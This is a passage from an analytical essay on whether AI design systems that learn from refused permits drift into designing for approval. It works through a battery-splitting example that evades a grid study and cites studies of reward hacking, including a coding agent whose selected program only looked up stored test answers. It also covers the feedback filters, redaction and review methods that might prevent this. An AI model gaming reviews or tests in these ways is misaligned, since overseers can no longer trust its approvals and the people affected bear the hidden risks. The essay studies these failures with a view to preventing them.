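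Filtering by subject may have the same bias. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. They did not test knowledge of institutions. If they are right, a filter could remove the exact limits in a building code but would have more trouble removing a general sense of how to get an official to change a decision. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless text that has passed a filter.

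Developers' current filters target other material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out harmful content, personal data and sexual material. A developer who wanted to remove text about institutions would have to build a new filter and would lose much useful engineering text. A model can learn to read without text about dangerous viruses, but it could hardly learn to understand a refusal letter if its training text contained no refusals.

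OAT3D avoids this problem because it does not read at all. It would still lack institutional knowledge after the revision loop, as long as a person turned every letter into dimensions and loads. That person would need the knowledge instead, and would have to decide how much of each letter to pass on.

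## When does learning the rules become designing for approval?

Once the town's AI knows that the grid operator wants a long study of anything above 5 MW, it could propose a single 4.9 MW battery. If the town runs about 4.5 MW short on its worst winter evening, and the original 8 MW mostly left room for growth, the smaller battery would serve the town. Or the AI could propose two 4.9 MW batteries side by side, each with its own fence, transformer and application. If the operator considers each application separately, neither battery needs a study. Together they could put 9.8 MW onto the network, which is more than the 8 MW that drew the objection.

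Both designs come from knowing that the limit is 5 MW per application, but only the single small battery is consistent with the reason for the limit. The study checks whether the network can cope. A single small battery makes network problems less likely, while the pair makes them more likely and also avoids the study.

Designing for approval means choosing features because they pass review, whether or not they serve the purpose of the review. A designer that worked this way might still produce the single battery, since that passes too, so we can infer little from one harmless design about how the designer chose it.

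### No plan required

The pair could arise without anyone planning it, even though it looks like a lawyer's trick. Suppose an AI keeps a library of designs for towns that want about 8 MW. One design in a hundred happens to use two small batteries, perhaps because of an awkward plot. Pairs win approval 90% of the time, but single large batteries win it only 10% of the time because most towns give up when they hear about the study.

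If the AI copies approved designs for the next round of towns, each round multiplies the odds of a pair by nine. Pairs make up 8% of the designs after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. The AI doesn't need to represent the study, the operator or a reason to avoid either. Drexler's proposed architecture includes a library of this kind, although it also scores designs against objectives. An objective about strain on the network could stop the increase in pairs, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

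### The audit argument

An overloaded cable is not the only concern. If an AI learns what passes, an approval may stop telling people much about the design.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data about a made-up city, then about stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the developers run the system on the real city and build the result?

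The answer depends partly on what the system knows about people. If it knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models human judgement, it may have fitted the design to that judgement. Applied to a permit office, the argument runs as follows:

1. A review is informative only if the designer has not fitted the design to the reviewer.
2. Learning about the reviewer fits the design to the reviewer.
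3. So the more a designer learns about the reviewer, the weaker the evidence that a pass provides.

An invented example shows how much weaker a review's approval could become as evidence that a design is sound. Suppose half of all designs are sound, and a reviewer passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. A design that passes is then 82% likely to be sound. If designers learn enough about the reviewer to get 80% of unsound designs through, that likelihood falls to 53%, barely better than the 50% with no review.

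Both premises are too strong as stated. If an inspector tests a beam by loading it until it breaks, a designer can fit the beam to the inspector only by making it strong. Fitting a design to its reviewer does harm only where the designs that pass differ from the good ones, and Kumar and Garrabrant limit their worry to those cases. Learning about a reviewer leads a designer to exploit the knowledge only if something also selects designs by their chance of passing. But a revision loop does this, because implementers keep asking for new designs until one passes.

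Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. The student's score goes up but becomes a worse guide to what they know. Refusal letters are the equivalent of past tests for a design-only AI.

### From the outer loop to the inner one

Keeping the system ignorant of people does not remove the problem entirely. If the developers notice a flaw in the transit AI's design, they will reject the design and debug the system, but if they miss the flaw, they will leave the system alone. Over many versions, this favours systems whose flaws the developers cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, because people select the systems from outside. They consider in-loop optimisation, which happens inside the system as it searches for a good output, more dangerous because it is stronger and happens more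 often.

Their essay is not about implementers' reports, but such reports shift pressure from the outer loop to the inner one. Without reports, a refusal affects the AI only when its developers change something, which might happen ten times a year. With reports, the AI can build its own imitation of the grid operator and screen candidates against it. It might screen 1,000 layouts for each of 100 projects, or 100,000 in total. The real operator then sees only the designs that passed. The screening removes most of the bad designs that the operator would have caught but leaves the ones it would have missed.

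Even a system that never received a report would learn something about people from its tasks. The transit system that Kumar and Garrabrant imagine, for example, is hard to specify without some model of its passengers. The AI could also learn about reviewers from requests for batteries. If 40 towns in a row asked for 4.9 MW and none asked for 5.1 MW, it could infer a threshold near 5 MW before anyone refused a design.

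### Firms with 49 employees

Real data contain traces like this. In France, companies took on extra duties when they reached 50 employees, including a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Firms also tended to stay just below the threshold: about 12% of those with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. The paper estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and, because French wages are slow to fall, about 3.4% of GDP.

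Some firms may have done what the pair of batteries does. A company that wants 50 employees can split into two firms of 25 under the same owner, although it must then file separate accounts and show that the two operate independently. Garicano and colleagues found the same drop among firms that belonged to no group, so splitting cannot explain all of it. But when they counted each group's subsidiaries as one firm, the drop became less pronounced, as we would expect if some owners had split their companies.

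Later work found that firms could stay below the line more easily by under-reporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee. In the rebuilt data, the peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms with 50 or more employees had declared a smaller number on their tax forms. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, under-reporting by two jumped among firms with 51, and so on.

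Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reports mattered much, because employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and prison. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the tax office neither checked the declared number nor used it to calculate tax. Declaring a false number also helped firms avoid having a works council. Among firms with a single site, the share with a council rose from about 25% to 60% where the declared size reached 50. It did not jump where the rebuilt size reached 50, although the law depended on a measure much closer to the rebuilt size.

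The original estimate of the economic cost is therefore probably too high, but the case is more worrying as an example of designing for approval, because many firms made only their paperwork fit the rule, and paperwork is all a design-only AI produces. The AI's equivalent would be a battery documented at 4.9 MW with equipment that can deliver 8 MW.

### Cars built for a crash test

Designing for approval does not require fraud. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced a test in which a barrier strikes the front corner on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles to strengthen them, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating of "good".

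IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with that rating. One earned a good rating, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the structure gave way by up to 13 inches more than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

The carmakers had broken no rule, and IIHS had even encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that helped them improve more vehicles quickly. Countries that drive on the left run an older crash test on the opposite side, so a car for the global market has to pass it on both. The RAV4 did about equally well on either side in that test, and its sides differed only in the newer one, which nobody had been running on the passenger side.

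The gap between driver-side and passenger-side protection shrank once IIHS began rating the passenger side. IIHS (2017) announced that its top award would require a decent passenger-side rating, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated were good. These cars were newer than the SUVs IIHS had tested earlier and were a different type of vehicle, so the comparison is rough, but none had the weak structure found in some of those SUVs.

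### Feedback loops in language models

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without improving what the score stands for. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed that feedback can cause it without further training. They had a language model edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the model scored each version and suggested improvements, and people with a background in the humanities later scored the essays using the same criteria.

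With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 and varied by criterion. Human scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising along with the model's, but those for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell.

In this experiment, both the writer and the reviewer went wrong. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. When the writer and reviewer saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the model's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. A permit officer does not share a model or a memory with the AI, so the town faces less danger from this cause. The danger would grow if the office used a similar language model to check applications.

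*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests selection more directly. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge without access to the right answers picked the program it rated highest. Compared with taking one program at random, picking from 16 increased the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Nobody trained the model to please the judge, so the experiment shows that repeated selection is enough to widen the gap. It also suggests that selection by people outside the system is safe only when it is rare, since 16 candidates is not many.

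Zhou also derives a limit on the damage. A judge can wrongly pass only wrong designs, so the gap cannot exceed the share of designs that are wrong. In one test with school mathematics, where only about 20% of answers were right, the limit was 79 points, and training on the judge's approval produced a gap of 74. When the model could reason at length and got 84% right, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 9. Designing for approval is therefore most likely, and most harmful, where good designs are hard to find.

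Judges also made far fewer mistakes when they had to write down their own answer before comparing it with the one they were judging. On the mathematics problems, this cut the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted from 72% to 1%. A grid operator could similarly work out what the network can carry before reading the application. But the method needs a competent judge, and it made the smallest model in the coding test slightly worse.

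*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the pair of batteries. It tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones, especially on large programs. Similarly, each 4.9 MW battery passes its own review, but nobody reviews their combined effect.

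In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search process dropped it in favour of a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between scores on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking, but much of it looks like ordinary failure to build something difficult. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and current models are stronger than any in the study. Better tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for a database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points.

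*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality of the reviewer made a large difference. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions while another model checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak checker, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

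Even the strong checker could not make up for gaps in the list. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred those from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, which the list rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, a careful permit officer with an incomplete rulebook can approve a design that is worse overall.

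### Why understanding a rule can make a design safer

Most regulatory objections protect somebody, and a designer who understands them can build safer things. Nobody seems to have counted how many are protective, but three of the town's four plausibly are. Spacing rules limit fires, an approved inverter is less likely to disturb the network, and the study protects other customers. The fourth, the requirement for a domestic transformer, protects an industry.

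The crash tests support this reply. Drivers got stronger cars because manufacturers learned exactly what IIHS would measure. Feedback also improves AI systems' work by at least some measures. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) found that average scores rose from 59% to 76% after models received comments and revised their projects. But the models that wrote the comments also gave the scores, so the scores may partly reflect the fitting that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about. Some models also improved considerably when they could revise without comments.

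The reply is strongest when the AI learns the reasons behind rules. An AI that knows only the 6-metre distance might put a storage shed in the gap between two containers, which would meet the requirement but help a fire spread. If it knows that the officer is worried about fire spreading, it can keep the gap clear or propose containers that have passed a fire test. But an AI needs only the threshold to find the pair of batteries that avoids the study, and if it doesn't know the threshold's purpose, it lacks the information to see that this is a bad idea.

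Understanding the purpose doesn't guarantee that the AI will serve it. The French employers presumably knew what a works council was for. The AI also needs an objective that gives weight to the purpose, or a reviewer who can tell when a design defeats it.

### What separates the two

Each of the town's four rules allows one response that serves its purpose and another that only passes.

| Rule | Serves the purpose | Only passes | What would expose it |
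|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres between containers | A clear gap | A gap with a storage shed in it | A visit after construction |
| Inverter from the utility's list | A listed model with its approved settings | A listed model with other settings | A test on site |
| Domestic transformer | One from a domestic factory | An import in a domestic case | A check on where the parts came from |
| 5 MW without a study | One 4.9 MW battery | Two 4.9 MW batteries side by side | Adding up all the applications on one line |

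Some responses can pass a review without serving its purpose because the review checks a stand-in for what matters, such as a distance or a model number. A fire test is harder to pass this way because the container has to resist fire. When a review must use a stand-in, its reliability depends heavily on who supplies the facts. The French tax office relied on employers to report their number of employees, while the social security records came from payroll files that were much harder to falsify.

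The scope of the review also matters. An operator that adds up applications can handle the pair, just as crash-testing both sides of a car leaves no untested side to neglect. But a reviewer can widen the scope only after somebody notices what it leaves out. IIHS took four years to publish its passenger-side results, and an AI that serves hundreds of towns could spread a bad design much faster than that.

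A practical test for a single doubtful design is to tell the reviewer everything and see whether they still approve it. The town would lose nothing by explaining the single battery to the grid operator. If it put both halves of the pair on one map, the operator would probably ask for the study. The test works only if somebody knows what to disclose, and in the library of copied designs, perhaps nobody would know why pairs had become so common. Close inspection is not always enough either. Two of the SUVs looked the same on both sides even after engineers removed the bumper covers, and IIHS found the difference only by crashing them.

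## Can reports be stripped of institutional content before the AI sees them?

Developers who want an AI to learn less from refusals could add a feedback filter, which is any step that removes or rewrites content in a report before the AI receives it. The town's AI has to know that its containers must stand 6 metres apart, but it may not need to know that a fire authority exists.

### Drexler's specification generator

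*MDL Intelligence Distillation*, the 2015 report in which Drexler proposed building compact learners, ends with an outline of an engineering system that has such a filter built in. He wanted people to be able to talk to the system while little general information about the world reached the parts that do the designing. The system works in steps:

1. An engineer describes the task to a "chat-and-sketch bot", which knows the engineer's language and the conventions of the field. The bot turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria.
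2. A specification generator turns these into a formal, "essentially physical" description of the task.
3. Design generators propose candidates and can draw on a catalogue of earlier designs.
4. Separate design evaluators test the candidates, with help from simulations, and score them against physical constraints and performance criteria.
5. A curator adds designs to the catalogue if they are new and perform well.
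6. A specification explainer translates in the other direction, so that the bot can present a design or tell the engineer that a requirement is ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet.

Drexler expected the cycle to repeat, so news of a refusal would enter the same way as the original request. Suppose the town's engineer tells the bot that the fire authority wants 6 metres. The bot redraws the plan with wider gaps, and the specification generator turns the drawing into a minimum distance between two boxes. The design generators receive only that distance. The formal description has no way to express "fire authority", so nobody has to delete the words. The specification generator therefore acts as a feedback filter, though its main purpose is to state the task precisely.

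Drexler did not analyse reports of institutional refusal. He listed filtering at human interfaces among the topics that needed more work, and his examples of tasks come from ordinary engineering. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes AI learning that is "auditable, filtered, and factored", but does not explain how to filter a report of a refused permit. It also recommends automated redaction and limits on the rate of disclosure, but for rivals who want to show each other some information and protect the rest.

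### Five filters for the town's reports

The table applies five filters to the report about the containers. The last column uses the simplified town from earlier, which has four features with ten options each. With unfiltered reports, the AI gets all four corrections at once and its second design passes.

| Filter | What the AI receives | Most designs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Names and agencies removed | Permit refused; spacing must be 6 metres | 2 |
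| Reason code | Fault: spacing | 10 |
| Physical requirement only | Minimum spacing: 6 metres | 2 |
| Verdict only | Rejected | 10,000 |
| Verdicts batched or delayed | Rejected, a year later | 10,000, over a much longer time |

Removing names and agencies hides very little. The AI still learns that somebody refuses permits, that a list of accepted inverters exists and that the project's funding depends on where parts come from. A model that has read about fire authorities could easily guess who objects to the spacing of lithium batteries. With the filter, the AI needs no extra designs in one town, but it makes errors across towns because it can't tell which of them share an authority. It may space batteries 6 metres apart in a town where the local authority requires only 4. Labels such as "Agency A" would prevent this, but they would also let the AI build a profile of Agency A.

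A reason code replaces the report with an entry from a fixed list. The AI learns which features to change but not what to change them to, so it may need ten designs, or 37 if each report gives only the first fault. How much the codes reveal depends on who writes the list. A code for "part made in the wrong country" would show the AI that somebody cares where parts come from, even before a tender failed. Vaguer codes reveal less but make mistakes more likely. If "site layout" covers both the containers and the access road, the AI may keep widening the gaps between containers when the road is the problem.

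Passing on only the physical requirement requires no extra designs and hides the refusal completely. Of the five filters, this one offers the best trade-off for a single project. The AI may still suspect that a number is a convention if it is round, or if it is a distance that the AI's fire simulations don't support. Errors typically come from not knowing the rule's purpose, such as placing the storage shed in the gap. The AI would also never suggest fire-tested containers, because it doesn't know that evidence could change the number.

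The real town has a minimum spacing and a maximum output, so an AI that sees only verdicts could take a shortcut that the simplified town doesn't allow. It could set the spacing to 30 metres and the output to 1 MW, which would satisfy both rules, and then search only the inverters and transformers. With ten of each, that leaves at most 100 combinations. The town would get its permit sooner, but the battery would be tiny and the plot huge.

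Delaying a verdict doesn't hide any of the information in it, and it lets mistakes spread. If ten towns a month use the AI and every verdict comes a year late, about 120 designs may repeat the same fault before the first refusal arrives.

Combining verdicts doesn't always hide more from the AI. Suppose it learns only that two of the four batteries passed in the earlier example, where the towns wanted 3, 4.5, 5.5 and 8 MW. If it assumes that there is a maximum output, it can infer that the two smaller ones passed, which is everything it would have learned from four separate verdicts. The count would reveal less if the designs also had different inverters, because the AI couldn't tell which feature had caused the refusals.

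### Slower learning

None of the five filters stops the AI from learning what passes. The growth rates that Xu and colleagues derived show how much harder learning becomes when the reasons are missing, and for a large design it may become impractical. Even so, the filter only delays learning, and the towns have more permits refused in the meantime.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, proved a more general limit on how many extra mistakes a learner makes when it gets less feedback. Their learner faces a series of cases and picks one of k possible answers each time. In one version, it then finds out the right answer. In the other, it finds out only whether its own answer was right. The best learner makes at most on the order of k times as many mistakes in the second version, and for some problems it makes that many.

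If the AI chooses among ten inverters for each town, bare verdicts could therefore lead to roughly ten times as many refusals as corrections would. If it chooses among 10,000 complete designs, the factor could be roughly 10,000. With two options, the filter achieves nothing, because refusing one reveals that the other is correct. The proof assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, but a second version allows for some feedback that contradicts the best candidate.

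An experiment with language models found a much smaller penalty. *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to produce graphs (networks of points and links) that met written requirements. A program checked each graph, and the model could revise it. Feedback that reported only a pass or a fail provided 75% of the gain. But these models had been given the requirements and needed only a warning that they had missed one. An AI that has to discover the requirements would probably lose much more.

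Wei and colleagues tried 24 combinations of feedback type and number of rounds, and none made a difference to requirements that depended on knowledge of a particular field. They suggest that models need to look up the missing knowledge instead, which a design-only AI behind a filter could not do.

### Objections with no physical equivalent

A specification generator can pass on a distance or a power limit, but some objections are not about the design. For example, planners might refuse the town's battery because nobody consulted the neighbours. A person or program, here called the translator, then has to decide what to tell the AI.

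If the translator reports the refusal without a reason, the AI will change a design that had nothing wrong with it. If the translator invents a physical reason, such as a noise limit, the AI may specify quieter and more expensive equipment for every later town. The best response is to tell the AI nothing while the town consults its neighbours and applies again with the same drawings. But the translator has to withhold the refusal from the start, because an AI that sees the same design fail in March and pass in June can infer that approval depends on something other than the design.

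The transformer is a harder case because the AI has to avoid imported ones. An imported transformer and a domestic one may have the same rating, size and efficiency, so no physical requirement would exclude only the imported one. The translator could delete the imports from the AI's parts catalogue, but if the catalogue names manufacturers, the AI may notice that whole companies are missing. Leaving out manufacturers' names would be safer. The AI would specify a 5 MVA transformer of a certain size and efficiency, and the implementers would buy a domestic one that fits. If domestic factories don't make that rating, the translator can give the AI the available ratings as a physical requirement.

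A translator in a hurry might prefer a false physical reason, such as an efficiency limit that only domestic transformers happen to meet. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar trick on medical case descriptions. An editing program swapped words that revealed a patient's sex for their opposites, so "she" became "he". A language model that read the edited text gave the patient's true sex an average probability of 25%. This rose to 77% when the researchers told the model about the swap, so the trick had misled the model without removing the information.

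A design-only AI would have no one to explain the trick. It might find that the efficiency limit varied between projects for no engineering reason, which it could check with the simulator. Until then, it would treat the false limit as real and might reject a better transformer for a project with no import restrictions.

### Patterns across many sites

A physical requirement for one site reveals little about its source, but requirements for many sites can reveal it. In the earlier example of 40 towns along a road, the grid threshold changed once, from 5 MW to 1 MW. If a filter passed on only the threshold for each town, the AI would still see that pattern.

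The translator could try to hide the towns' locations, but the AI needs each site's soil, climate and altitude, which partly reveal where it is. Giving every town the strictest limit would remove the pattern, but if 20 towns have a limit of 5 MW and 20 have a limit of 1 MW, it would cut the total capacity they could build without a study from 120 MW to 40 MW.

Random padding is cheaper, but it becomes less effective as reports accumulate. Suppose the translator hides the figure of 6 metres by giving each town a random distance between 6 and 7 metres. One report would give the AI a number like 6.58, which looks like the result of a calculation. After 40 reports, the smallest number would on average be only about 2 centimetres above 6 metres.

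Current language models are good at combining weak clues. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the classic problem of matching anonymous Netflix film ratings to the people who gave them. In the version with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In other tests, the agents compared clues with public evidence. A design-only AI with no institutional knowledge would lack that evidence, so it might find the line between the two groups of towns but not know whose line it was. An AI that had read about grid operators could probably name the operator.

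### How much survives rewriting

Nobody seems to have tested filters on refused permits, but several teams have measured what remains after software removes private details from text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) used patient descriptions from medical exam questions. The researchers assumed that a snooper knew three facts about a patient, used those facts to find the matching record, and measured how much of the original information it still revealed.

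| What the researchers did to the records | Information still available | Medical questions answered correctly with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 69% |
| Removed identifiers with Microsoft's Azure tool | 74% | 67% |
| Had GPT-4o guess and remove personal details, three times | 47% | 62% |
| Generated artificial records from the real ones | 48% | 61% |
| Generated artificial records with differential privacy | 8% to 10% | 41% to 42% |

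Differential privacy adds noise during training so no single record influences the result much. It was the only method that hid nearly everything, but it also made the records useless. The model that answered the questions scored 44% without any records.

These figures need careful interpretation because the measure doesn't separate useful facts from private ones, and much of the surviving information was medical and a doctor would want to keep it. In the battery example, one fact can be both useful and private. The AI needs the 6 metres to design the site, but it is also evidence of the authority that demanded it.

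*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured separately how much sensitive information redaction removes and how much other information it keeps. It used 514 texts, mostly corporate and government emails, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. Each text came with a policy on what to hide, such as the terms of a negotiation. The most thorough method removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the others. Masking individual words kept 73% to 85% of the other facts but removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably redact better, but they are also better at working out what was removed.

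*Privasis* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 deleted the time of a patient's last lithium dose from a record but left enough other details to reconstruct it. Removing the fire authority from a report about the town's battery could fail in the same way if the report still required a hydrant and a road wide enough for a 12-tonne vehicle.

Filters work better when they are given exact rules for what each reader may see. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested a filter that edits messages between AI agents according to who will receive them. It reduced leakage from 96.7% to about 29%, close to the result for blanket redaction, while preserving 94.1% of the disclosures that the rules allowed. Blanket redaction preserved only 20.5%. A 29% leak rate would still be far too high for developers who want to keep an AI ignorant of institutions, since one detailed message may be enough to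 inform it.

All these methods search a text for what to remove and let everything else through. Drexler's specification generator passes on only what fits its format, so it should hide much more. For example, it would describe a hydrant to the AI as a pipe with a certain flow rate. But institutional content could still get through a strict format. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, the most leakage after filtering came from the structured fields that agents fill in to use software tools, partly because the filter was worse at detecting secrets there. A free-text box for "notes" on a specification form would be an obvious weak point.

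### The Ladder

Another approach is to limit how much feedback the AI gets, whatever its subject. Blum and Hardt (2015) did this in *The Ladder* for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions and the organiser scores them on hidden test data. Much like an AI designing for approval, a contestant who keeps adjusting to the published scores ends up fitting the quirks of that data, so the scores overstate how good the predictions are.

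Under the Ladder, the organiser remembers each contestant's best published score. If a new entry beats it by more than a chosen margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old one. The contestant therefore learns nothing new from small improvements, which may be luck.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the published score is very likely to stay close to the true quality of the contestant's best entry. With k entries and n items of test data, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Because k appears only inside a logarithm, even a huge number of entries adds little error. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of k.

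The proof counts the possible histories of replies. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, a contestant can improve only about ten times, and all other replies are repeats. Blum and Hardt's formula limits the information in 1,000 replies to about 183 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a million replies, the limit is about 303 bits.

Although 183 bits is very little information about a large set of hidden test data, it can describe a lot about an institution. Ten bits were enough to find the grid operator's limit among 1,024 candidates, so 183 bits could describe 18 such limits.

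A permit also has no score to improve, so with the Ladder, a project would produce a series of replies meaning "no better than before" and then an acceptance. This is the same as verdict-only feedback. The translator could create a score by counting objections and reporting the count only when it reaches a new low. But in the simplified town, the AI could then change one feature at a time and wait for the count to fall. It would need at most 37 designs, the same maximum as if it were told the first wrong feature each time.

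Using the AI in many towns weakens the protection further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Each town is like a new account because it needs its own verdict. A competition can ban second accounts, but a town still needs its permit even if another town already has one. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also showed that an attacker could exploit the best score itself by building up a model step by step.

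The Ladder was designed to keep contestants' scores accurate, not to keep contestants ignorant, so it may suit the reviewer better than the developers. A grid operator could run a second, hidden check on each design and disclose very little about the result. The operator's approval would still be informative even if the AI knew who the operator was.

### The translator's position

Most of these filters need a translator who understands the refusal. To reduce a refusal letter to "6 metres", the translator has to know which sentence is binding, whether the number is negotiable, and whether the objection is about the design at all.

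A human translator will make mistakes, especially after hundreds of similar letters. The redaction studies above tested software, so they don't measure how often a tired engineer would slip. If the engineer handles 99% of reports correctly, about five in 500 will still contain something that should have been removed, and the chance that all 500 are clean is below 1%. The AI could learn more about the authority from one letter forwarded by accident, with its legal basis and appeal procedure, than from a hundred bare requirements.

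The translator will also want to explain the requirements. Suppose the containers don't fit on the town's plot with 6 metres between them. In Drexler's system, the specification explainer would report that the requirements are inconsistent and wait for an answer. The quickest answer is that the fire authority may accept 3 metres if it sees a test report. A careful translator could offer the same choice in physical terms, as either 6 metres between ordinary containers or 3 metres between containers that can withstand a specified fire. This is better than either number alone, but writing it takes more time and a better understanding of the authority.

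An AI translator would not get tired, but it would still make errors. Jeon and colleagues found that 3.36% of the facts in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 had no support in the originals. In a battery specification, an invented fact could become a false rule. When a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, received texts a piece at a time, the share of sensitive facts it removed fell from 64% to 55%, because some passages were revealing only in light of later ones. The same problem could affect implementers' reports, which also arrive in pieces, often months apart.

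A poor translation can be worse than a bare verdict. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a system that searches for better ways to set up the software around a language model. In one text-classification task, the best accuracy it found was 41.0% when it was given only scores, 34.9% when it was given scores with a written summary, and 57.0% when it was given full records of what had happened. The summaries probably lowered accuracy by obscuring which step had failed. This was a single test, but a translator could cause the same problem by reducing a detailed objection to "improve the site layout".

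Developers could ask a second model to check the first one's translations. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models improved when a reliable program checked their answers, but did much worse when a language model did the checking. Current models are far stronger, though, and an ordinary program could do part of the job, such as confirming that every number in the specification appears in the original letter. A person would still have to compare the two documents to find a number attached to the wrong part.

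The most serious problem with an AI translator is that it would know about officials, appeals and thresholds, which the developers wanted to keep out of the system. It would write the specifications but not the designs. If developers judged it by how many designs passed, it might learn to ask for two separate 4.9 MW batteries instead of one 8 MW battery. The design generators would draw them without knowing that a threshold existed, and anyone inspecting the generators would find no trace of a plan to avoid the study. A human translator with a deadline could write the same specification. Drexler warned that people could combine safe components into a risky system, and this would be a simple way to do it.

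## Can the system be made to forget, or never be told?

Even a careful translator will let some institutional content through, and that content matters more if it accumulates. Developers could limit what the system or its stored designs carry from one revision or project to the next. They could also keep the results of implementers' attempts out of the system's training, or ask implementers not to report failures at all.

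### Where a lesson can stay

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model retains nothing between calls, so the user has to supply any earlier answer again in the new prompt. The internal activity that produces a response usually disappears once the response ends, according to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026).

Products built around these models retain information. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three layers of memory: the weights (the numbers set by training), the current prompt, and outside stores such as logs and documents, from which software copies selected material into later prompts. A design system can also keep lessons in its catalogue of past designs and in the drawing it is revising.

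| Place | What the town's reports could leave there | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The text of all four reports | Start a new conversation |
| Memory store | A note that the fire authority wants 6 metres | Delete the note |
| Weights | A habit of placing containers 6 metres apart | Restore an earlier version of the model |
| Catalogue | An approved battery with 6-metre gaps | Remove the design |
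| Design under revision | The 6-metre gaps | Start again from a blank sheet |

Reports change the weights only if someone trains the model on them or on their results. Information from reports can build up in the other four places during ordinary use.

Developers might prefer a memory that keeps technical lessons and drops institutional ones. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) tested something similar by asking systems to remember a user's preferences on one topic only. When the user only implied which topic mattered, the leak rate for other preferences was 12.5% with the paper's memory system and 29.4% with a fine-tuned model that worked from its prompt. With explicit instructions, the fine-tuned model's rate was 10.5%. Separating a 6-metre gap from the authority behind it is harder than separating one topic from another, so deleting a memory looks safer than telling the system what to ignore.

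### Starting every task from the same state

In his 2015 report on compact learners, Drexler proposed a simple form of deletion called checkpoint/restart. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. If every task starts from the same checkpoint, the system carries nothing over from the previous task. He thought engineers would find this natural, since a system that doesn't change between tasks behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

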